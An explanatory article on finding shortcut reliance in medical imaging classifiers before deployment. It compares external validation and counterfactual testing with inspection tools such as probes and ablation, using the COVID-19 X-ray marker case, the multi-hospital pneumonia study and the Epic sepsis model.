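# Inspecting a model's internals versus testing its behaviour to find shortcut reliance before deployment

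## Shortcuts and the two ways to look for them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its task using a cue, called a shortcut, that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. A model that relies on a shortcut can score very well in development and then fail wherever the cue no longer accompanies the right answer, so it is important to find this reliance before deployment. Developers can look for it in two broad ways. Behavioural testing uses only inputs and outputs. Testers give the model chosen data and compare its predictions. Inspection reads or alters the model's internals, which are its activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input), its weights, and its gradients (which measure how much the output changes when something earlier in the computation changes slightly).

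### A marker on a chest film

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network the same way to find out what it had learned. Their positive images came from an online collection of 408, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. Their negative images came from a single American hospital's archive of 112,120. Since each label had its own source, any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly, whether or not it had anything to do with lungs. One such difference was the style of the laterality marker, a letter or metal token that radiographers place near the edge of the film to show which side of the patient is which.

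Heat maps of the network's decisions frequently highlighted the markers. DeGrave and colleagues then took one positive and one negative film and swapped only their markers. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative film, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive film, a factor of roughly 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score by more. A single pair of films is a small sample, but the control makes clumsy editing an unlikely explanation for the effect.

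The network had nonetheless passed the usual test. Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is a same-site test, meaning that the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data. It detects a model that has merely memorised its training films, but it cannot detect one that reads markers, because the markers accompany the labels in the test films exactly as they did in training.

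Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task. A network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work equally well on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned, even with a larger dataset. The network had learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing.

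Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on data like the training data and badly on other data. This definition is slightly too narrow for auditing, because some shortcuts also work on data from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that their network relied partly on how patients were positioned, and the difference in positioning recurred in a second pair of collections from Spain. Defining a shortcut as a rule that lacks a proper connection with the task covers these cases, but someone must then judge which connections are proper. For example, *Mask of Truth* describes a model that detects enlarged hearts using both the heart and pacemakers. Pacemakers are associated with enlarged hearts, but neither causes the other, and few doctors would accept a pacemaker as a sign of the condition.

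### Scores and behavioural tests

Most studies in this field report a classifier's quality as its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, suppose a model gives two patients with pneumonia scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the model ranks the sick patient higher in all but one, the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6. Its AUC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

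Now suppose the model uses only the marker. If both sick films carry one hospital's marker and both healthy films carry another's, it ranks every pair correctly and the AUC is 1. At a third hospital, where all four films carry the same marker, it gives all four the same score. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Real models can come close to this. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained a COVID-19 classifier on a popular public dataset. Its AUC was 1.00 on films from that dataset and 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections.

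Zhang and colleagues used external validation, a test on data from a site or source that supplied no training data. In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one feature of a single input and checks whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Researchers can't change a patient's sex in an image by cutting and pasting, so for such attributes they use image generators. *AI alignment in medical imaging* examines whether the prediction would change if the same patient had a different demographic attribute and everything else stayed the same. *RoentMod* applies the idea to disease. Its generator adds one condition to a clear film, and the testers record whether the model's predictions for other conditions also rise.

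A stress test deliberately changes the whole test set, for instance by adding noise, switching to another scanner or altering the mix of patients, and compares the model's scores before and after. Moving the stars and moons was a stress test. A counterfactual test has the advantage of comparing two versions of the same case, so a change in the prediction points to the edited feature, provided the edit altered nothing else.

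### Tools for looking inside

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, usually as a heat map over the image. A concept direction is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept people have a name for, and the tester measures how sensitive the prediction is to movement along it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to see what information they contain. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls these candidate features, because someone still has to establish what each one means and whether it affects the output. Ablation switches off part of the model to see what depends on it. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026),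 the tester sets the part's activation to zero or to an average value and measures the loss in performance.

The tools provide different information, and attribution maps are easy to overinterpret. They show where in an image the model found evidence, but not what that evidence was. A bright patch over the shoulder might reflect bone, posture or the edge of the film. The maps also help little when the cue has no location. Zhang and colleagues, for example, traced shortcuts in their public dataset to contrast and sharpness, which are properties of the entire image.

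Ablation tests what a component does by switching it off. If the prediction then collapses, the component mattered, which no heat map can establish. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to experiments on language models in which later components partly made up for the ones researchers had switched off. A component may therefore have a real role even if switching it off has little effect. When the effect is large, further experiments are still needed to show exactly how the component works.

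### Four things an audit may deliver

An audit can flag that a model may rely on a shortcut, identify the shortcut, measure how much the model relies on it, or provide a reason to deploy the model or hold it back. A method that is good for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

External validation often shows that something is wrong with a model without showing what. When DeGrave and colleagues tried their network on films from other hospitals, it lost half of its predictive performance, and they could not tell from the drop alone whether the cause was the markers, the patients' posture or something else. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, argue that tests on unfamiliar data in general can reveal failures but do not locate the part of the image behind them.

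Developers need to know what a shortcut is before they can fix it. They can crop out a marker, but they can do little if they know only that the AUC fell. Shortcuts are easy to name, but many of the names are wrong. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) built medical image classifiers whose decisions split exactly into a handful of components, then compared each component with records of how the images were produced. Across their datasets, five components tracked some detail of image production more closely than anything else on record. "A flag only names a suspect," they write, and only one of the five held up when tested. That component tracked the view position of chest X-rays, meaning whether the beam passed through the patient from back to front or, as is usual for sicker patients X-rayed at the bedside, from front to back.

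A measure quantifies how much predictions depend on the shortcut. For view position, Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88 on X-rays where relying on the view would favour the right answer and 0.66 where it would favour the wrong one. The gap is large, but the two groups contain different patients, and some of it may arise because disease is easier to see in people too ill to stand. Their evidence is stronger for a shortcut they created themselves. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in a set of skin images and on 5% of the other images, then trained a classifier on the result. When they moved the dot to the other classes in the test images, accuracy fell by 25.1 percentage points. Removing the one component that carried most of the dot's influence raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%. A model can rely on a shortcut partially, as the one that used both heart and pacemaker did,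 so a yes-or-no answer omits much of what a buyer would want to know.

Even a good measure of shortcut reliance is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model. A classifier that relies on view position may do little harm in a hospital that mixes bedside and standing films much as the training hospital did, but much more in a clinic that takes no bedside films. The decision also depends on the consequences of errors and on what doctors would use instead. An audit gives a reason to deploy or to hold back only when it connects the measured reliance with the conditions of use, which requires knowledge that is not in the model's activations or test scores.

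### Information a model encodes and information it uses

A model encodes a piece of information if someone can recover it from the activations, and uses that information if its predictions depend on it. Much of the dispute over inspection comes from this difference, because several of the tools detect whether information is encoded, while a model relies on a shortcut only if it uses the information.

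X-rays contain a lot of information besides signs of disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a network could identify the source hospital system for more than 99.9% of the films from two large archives. A network trained to find pneumonia probably retains some of this kind of information, which may or may not affect its diagnosis.

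Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both quantities on 230,697 chest X-rays from one hospital. They ran each X-ray through a general-purpose image model and kept the embedding, the list of numbers that the model's final layer produces. They then used probes to predict 24 patient attributes from the embeddings. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear formula could predict from that attribute, trained a new classifier on the remainder for each of ten chest findings, and measured how far the AUC fell. They repeated this for six models.

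| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute (encoding) | Average fall in AUC for chest findings after its removal (use) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probes identified sex most accurately, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to identify, yet removing it had the largest effect of all 24. An auditor who ranked possible shortcuts by probe accuracy would therefore have wrongly prioritised sex over heart failure. A classifier's use of an attribute is also not necessarily a fault. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, and a chest X-ray classifier ought to respond to both. Kim and colleagues also note that a dependence of 0.018 does not by itself change an individual diagnosis.

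The experiment removed only the information that a linear formula could capture. A more flexible probe could still predict sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might still use them. A fall in AUC also shows only a statistical dependence, so it cannot distinguish reliance on heart failure from reliance on image features that tend to accompany it.

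The same gap between encoding and use appears outside medicine. In *The Objective Decides* (2026), models learned to predict physical systems, and a probe could read a conserved quantity from their activations almost perfectly even though the models did not use it. When the researchers changed the training objective to reward the quantity, the predictions came to depend on the same direction in the activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which researchers erased the information a probe had found and observed the model's behaviour. The probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the erasure changed that behaviour. The paper also cites highly accurate probes that had themselves taken a shortcut by picking up on the format of the task.

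*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests whether a model uses a patient attribute it encodes, such as age. The method trains versions of the model that encode the attribute more or less strongly, and checks whether the unfairness of their predictions rises and falls with the strength of the encoding. If it does, the model probably uses the attribute; if not, the encoding may be incidental. The auditor has to name the attribute beforehand, and the test gives a yes or no without estimating how strongly the model relies on it. The test also becomes unreliable if training fails to vary the strength of the encoding widely enough.

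## Testing a model on data from other sites

External validation is the most direct behavioural test for a shortcut specific to one hospital, but its result also depends on choices testers make before running the model. A careless choice can make a sound model's performance drop or hide a drop in a faulty model's performance.

### The procedure

A useful test site resembles the places that will use the model but differs from the training site in equipment, patients and routines, because those differences make shortcuts fail. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* (2026) describes two alternatives to the usual random split: holding out a whole site, which tests a change of equipment and patients, and holding out a later period, which tests changes in clinical practice. When there are several sites, *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing clinical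 AI, calls for separate results from each one, since a pooled average can hide the model's failure at one hospital.

The labels must mean the same thing at every site. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to hospitals, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan got worse results with the model than Epic had, and one of them explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used only billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from the labels rather than the model.

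Next, testers fix the threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm, before they see the correct answers for the new site's data. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a model can keep its AUC at a new hospital and still raise far too many false alarms. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe a detector of neck fractures that caught 85% of fractures on data like its training data and 86% in a group of older trauma patients. Its specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 such patients.

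With the threshold fixed, testers run the model and report its AUC and calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often patients have the disease, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have it. Calibration can fail while the AUC stays the same, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk, for example, doesn't change the ranking. Outside test sets are often small, so each figure needs a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

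Finally, testers compare the model's result on data from other sites with its same-site result and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. This comparison assumes that the same-site result is a fair baseline. The study that did most to establish external validation in this field shows that this assumption can fail badly.

### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for radiology work on outside data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of network to detect pneumonia on NIH X-rays, on Mount Sinai X-rays, and on both together, and tested each version on X-rays it had not seen.

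| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The joint model had the best same-site score, 0.931, but fell to 0.815 at Indiana, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.001).

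The joint model in the bottom row scored 0.931 on the pooled films, but only 0.733 on the NIH films and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films that made up the pool. On each hospital's films, it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's films. Its higher score on the pooled films came entirely from comparing patients in one hospital with patients in the other.

### Ranking patients by hospital alone

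In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of films were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The criteria for a positive label were also looser at Mount Sinai, where it was enough for the radiologist to mention pneumonia as a possibility.

We can use these prevalences to calculate how well a model could do without using any information from the lungs. The pooled test set contained 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 22,062 NIH films. At these prevalences, about 2,869 Mount Sinai films were positive and 5,519 were negative, while about 265 NIH films were positive and 21,797 were negative. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the positives, and NIH supplied 79.8% of the negatives.

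Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai film the same high score and every NIH film the same low one. A random pair of one positive and one negative film then falls into one of three cases:

- The positive film is from Mount Sinai and the negative film from NIH. The model ranks them correctly. The probability is 0.915 × 0.798 = 0.730.
- Both films are from the same hospital, so they tie. The probability is 0.915 × 0.202 + 0.085 × 0.798 = 0.253.
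- The positive film is from NIH and the negative film from Mount Sinai. The model ranks them wrongly, which adds nothing.

Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.730 + 0.253/2, or about 0.857. This always equals the average of the two shares, here 91.5% and 79.8%. When Zech and colleagues scored the films this way, they got 0.861. The small difference is probably because positives were slightly more common among the Mount Sinai test films than in that hospital's data as a whole. The published accuracy figures imply a prevalence of about 35.7% in the test films, and using that prevalence gives an AUC of 0.860.

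The same arithmetic accounts for the joint model's AUC of 0.931. About three quarters of the positive–negative pairs in the pooled test set contain one film from each hospital. Given its AUCs within the two hospitals, the joint model must have ranked about 98% of these mixed pairs correctly, which is about the same as ranking by hospital alone. Some of this could reflect real differences between the patients, since those at Mount Sinai were sicker. But the model separated sick from healthy patients only moderately well within each hospital, so it is unlikely to have separated them almost perfectly between hospitals from the appearance of the lungs.

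The joint model's AUC fell from 0.931 on pooled data from its training hospitals to 0.815 at Indiana mostly because the first score was inflated, rather than because the model broke down in Indiana. Its 0.815 was the highest score of the three models there, and it was higher than the joint model's score within either training hospital. Testers who pool data from several hospitals should therefore calculate the same-site AUC within each hospital before comparing it with anything.

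### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The explanation so far rests on arithmetic, but Zech and colleagues also tested it by experiment. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana films. The second column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each set.

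| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | AUC on pooled test films | AUC at Indiana (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

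When knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did equally well on data from its own sites and on data from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the same-site score rose by up to 0.16, but the Indiana score did not rise. The Indiana scores appear to fall, which would mean that the network had learned to recognise the hospital at the expense of recognising the disease, but their intervals overlap too much to be sure.

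A network could recognise the hospital almost perfectly, and could do so from most parts of the film. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal markers near the edge were especially informative, but cropping them out would have left many other parts of the film that identified the hospital.

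Similar clues existed within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were in inverted colours, with air appearing white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the films afterwards. A model could therefore score better on a same-site test at Mount Sinai by recognising the department.

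### The limits of 39 cases

Performance did not drop significantly in two of the comparisons with Indiana. The NIH model went from 0.750 to 0.725 (P = 0.580), and the Mount Sinai model from 0.802 to 0.756 (P = 0.273). Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so these results are weak evidence that the models transferred well.

The Mount Sinai model lost 0.046 at Indiana. The NIH model lost only slightly more at Mount Sinai, 0.055, but that drop was highly significant because Mount Sinai had more cases. Its test films included roughly 3,000 positives, which gave a confidence interval of 0.683 to 0.706. The interval for the Mount Sinai model at Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so the data were compatible with a serious loss of 0.13 or a small gain.

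When healthy patients are plentiful, the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of sick patients and shrinks roughly with the square root of that number. Halving the Indiana interval would have taken about 156 cases, which at a prevalence of 1% means more than 15,000 films. Testers can save effort by collecting extra positive cases. The neck-fracture test did this, using 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. However, Suleman and colleagues rated its patient selection as at high risk of bias, and a half-and-half sample cannot show how many alarms would be false in ordinary use.

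### How common drops are, and how rare the test is

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is the largest survey of performance drops on outside data in radiology. It compared the results of 86 published algorithms on data from the original site with their results on data from elsewhere. On outside data, 81% did at least slightly worse, whereas chance alone would produce a fall in about half. Performance fell by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 49% of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%. The researchers found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a developer cannot rely on a feature of the study design instead of testing on outside data.

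A more recent review by Suleman and colleagues found smaller losses, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03 in studies of CT and MRI models published between 2022 and mid-2025. Only six studies met their criteria, so this is weak evidence that models have improved. The review also suggests that training on data from several hospitals helps, which is consistent with how well the joint model performed at Indiana.

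Neither review shows how many of the drops in performance came from shortcuts. Performance also falls when the new patients are harder to diagnose or when the labels differ, and it can rise if the outside data contain unusually clear cases. A model that performs well at other sites may still rely on shortcuts, because some, such as the chest tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, occur in hospitals everywhere.

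Most developers either do not test their models on data from other sites or do not report doing so. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine-learning articles published from 2010 to 2023. Only 239 of roughly 6,500 articles (3.7%) mentioned external validation, and 232 of those appeared in the last five years of the period. The true rate is probably higher, because the search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, which missed studies that described external validation only in the main text, and because the total included articles that had no new model to validate. The rate is also higher in radiology. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep-learning articles from 2015 to 2019, found 77, or about one in seven, that validated their results externally and allowed a direct comparison with the same-site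 figures.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model when researchers at Michigan published an outside test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

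In later tests, the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), AUCs in external validations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that relied on another hospital's validation could easily have overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work on its own patients.

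The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which probably contributed to its poor results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons. Using these orders resembles a shortcut because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can predict sepsis from the order without telling them anything new.

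Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it did better at every site. But the alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed between systems; one had to set it at a score of 14 and another at 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alarm had sepsis. Because every site had supplied data for tuning, the study shows how well a tuned model works on later patients at the same hospital, but not how well it would work at a hospital that had not tuned it.

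### Repeated local validation

Experience with models like Epic's has led some researchers to question whether external validation should be the standard. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that good performance at one outside site cannot establish whether a model works, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, arguing that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. They also doubt that a model should work equally well everywhere. Care differs so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that they would want to know how a model could predict hospital readmissions equally well in all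 three.

They propose instead that each hospital validate the model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test at intervals. The hospital first runs the model on past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, scoring current patients without showing doctors the scores. Staff compare the scores with what happened to the patients, tune the model if necessary, and only then switch it on. Professional guidance has moved in a similar direction. *ESR Essentials* (2025), written by European imaging specialists, recommends that radiology departments test even approved products on data that reflect their own scanners and patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) also recommends adjusting the threshold where needed and monitoring the product continuously after installation.

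The case for local testing is strong when a hospital wants to know whether a product works on its patients, but weaker when the aim is to find shortcuts. Once a hospital has tuned a model on its own data, a local test is a same-site test and can miss shortcuts that work at that site. A model that had learned to tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays would pass every local test until the hospital replaced one of the machines. Repeating the test would then expose the problem, but only after the model had begun to make mistakes on real patients. Small hospitals would also struggle to collect enough cases for a precise result.

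*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, local and silent testing for a model that will stay in one institution and external validation for one that will be used elsewhere. This rule is sensible for measuring performance, but Zech and colleagues give better advice for finding shortcuts. They recommend testing on a varied group of outside hospitals even for a model intended for only one. A link between scanner and disease that holds in local data may not hold in data from other hospitals.

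### Predicting outside performance from home data

Developers who cannot get data from other sites have tried to estimate the drop in performance without it. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) destroy the medical content of the training data and check what a model can still learn. For an X-ray, they move all the pixels to random positions, which makes the image unreadable to a radiologist but preserves the number of pixels at each brightness level. They then train a new network on the scrambled images. If it does better than guessing, the brightness levels alone must predict the label, which the researchers attribute to differences in how hospitals acquired the images.

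They estimate the outside AUC by subtracting the scrambled network's advantage over guessing from the ordinary same-site AUC:

estimated outside AUC = same-site AUC − (scrambled AUC − 0.5)

They tried this on X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital notes. Some of their results follow, with small discrepancies due to rounding. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are large collections of chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford, respectively.

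| Training data and outside test | Same-site AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The estimate was closer to the truth than the same-site AUC in 8 of 11 comparisons, and it helped most where the same-site score was most inflated. For the model trained on CheXpert, whose performance dropped little at other sites, the same-site AUC was closer. Ong Ly and colleagues report an average error of 4 percentage points, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. The average absolute error is about 5 points, still far below the 20 points by which same-site scores overstated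 performance.

The large error on ECGs shows that the method is wrong to assume that whatever survives scrambling will be useless elsewhere. The network trained on scrambled ECGs reached an AUC of 0.60 on scrambled ECGs from another hospital, so some of the surviving information did carry over, and the method subtracted it anyway. The method can also make the opposite error and miss a shortcut based on a marker's shape, because two markers with different shapes but the same number of bright pixels look identical after scrambling. It also requires the training data and a second round of training, so developers can use it but most hospitals that buy a finished product can't.

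In the same experiments, training on more hospitals did not always improve performance at a new one. The network trained on MIMIC-CXR alone scored 0.73 on CheXpert. When the researchers added the NIH films to its training data, its same-site AUC stayed at 0.85, but its score on CheXpert fell to 0.69. Pooling can give a model more varied examples of disease, but the model can also learn to recognise which hospital a film came from and use that as a shortcut. The experiment with engineered prevalences suggests that whether pooling helps depends partly on how evenly the disease is spread across the hospitals.

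Another way to use data from the home site is to measure the model's internals. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five outside collections to find out which would treat groups of patients fairly in new hospitals. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the rate of missed illness, which reached 30 percentage points between some age groups on MIMIC-CXR.

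Models with a higher AUC on data from their training site also tended to have a higher AUC on data from other sites, even where the scores changed. Fairness was less predictable. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, fairness at the training site and fairness at other sites were negatively correlated in five and only weakly correlated in three more. For example, a model trained on CheXpert to recognise healthy chest X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate on CheXpert, but on MIMIC-CXR that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women.

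Yang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a model using only home data. They froze each model's internal features and trained a probe to predict patients' age, sex or race from them. Among models with a satisfactory AUC, those whose probes predicted these attributes least well were fairer on average in the outside collections than those with the smallest fairness gap on home data. The comparison covered 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and attribute.

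This modestly favours inspection, because a probe helped to choose between models when a behavioural test on data from the original site was a poor guide. A high probe score is still weak evidence against any single model, since a model may encode an attribute without using it. The probe was useful for ranking many models trained for the same task, and it improved the choice only on average. A developer who picks a model this way still has to test it on data from a particular hospital to find out whether it is fair there.

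## When a model passes at a new site and still relies on a shortcut

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut predicts the disease less well at the new site than it did in training. If it works about as well there, a model can rely on it heavily and still pass.

### The arithmetic of a shared shortcut

Suppose a classifier follows a shortcut in a share w of cases and judges the rest by the pathology, with accuracy a. At a given hospital, the shortcut agrees with the correct label at rate q. The classifier's accuracy there is:

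accuracy = wq + (1 − w)a

The table gives the result for a classifier that follows the shortcut in 60% of cases and is right in 80% of the others.

| Test site | Agreement of shortcut with label (q) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Hospital with similar routines | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hospital where the shortcut is right half the time | 0.50 | 0.62 |

At the hospital with similar routines, accuracy falls by 0.03. In a test on 500 films, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 would run from about 0.83 to 0.89, so testers could easily attribute the fall to chance. At the third hospital, the same classifier loses 0.27, which testers would notice.

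If a is the same at two sites, the drop between them equals w times the difference in q. Testers who know q at both sites can therefore estimate the reliance, w, by dividing the drop by the difference in q, which here gives 0.27/0.45 = 0.6. Without q, they cannot tell whether a small drop means that the model barely uses a shortcut or that the same shortcut works at both hospitals.

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses a similar case mathematically. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) A simple classifier receives two clues, a genuine sign and a shortcut. Li proves that it learns to follow only the shortcut whenever that is the more reliable clue in training. In one example, the genuine sign is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. At a new site where the shortcut is right 85% of the time,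 the classifier still beats one that uses the genuine sign. At another, where the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, it does worse than guessing. An auditor who tested only at the 85% site would have preferred the model that relies on the shortcut.

### Two COVID-19 datasets

In a study of COVID-19 classifiers, published as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2021, DeGrave and colleagues traced a drop in performance to a shortcut. They also made an early argument that external validation is not enough.

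The researchers used two datasets. The first, called the mixed dataset here and described earlier, combined positive films from an online collection with negative films from the NIH. The second was meant to be safer because all its films came from Spain's Valencia region. One hospital supplied 96,270 negative films, and several hospitals supplied 1,596 positive ones. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

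In the preprint, the AUC fell from 0.992 on same-site films to 0.76 on the other dataset in one direction, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the researchers' university, describes this as accuracy falling by half. That is true only if we measure performance from 0.5, the AUC for guessing, in which case the networks lost 47% of their advantage over guessing in one direction and 60% in the other.

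The Spanish dataset was therefore not much safer than the mixed one. Its positive and negative films came from the same region but from different sets of hospitals and periods, which may have been enough for a network to tell them apart. The result was also not limited to one network. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built and audited hundreds of models. Earlier groups had published instructions rather than trained models, and chance variation in training can produce different models from the same instructions.

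### Other explanations for a drop

A drop in performance does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut. In the formula above, a classifier that uses no shortcut (w = 0) would also fall from 0.89 to 0.62 if its accuracy on the pathology fell by that much. DeGrave and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind.

The first was that their network was too complex, since earlier work had suggested that larger models are more prone to learning irrelevant cues. But when they trained a smaller network and a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, the gap between same-site and outside performance did not shrink. The second was that they had trained the network to recognise 14 other findings along with COVID-19, but training it on fewer labels did not help either.

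The third explanation was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Many of the online films came from figures in scientific papers, whose authors probably chose images with visible disease. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal chest X-ray. A network that had correctly learned what COVID-19 looks like in the lungs would miss such patients. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish films, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

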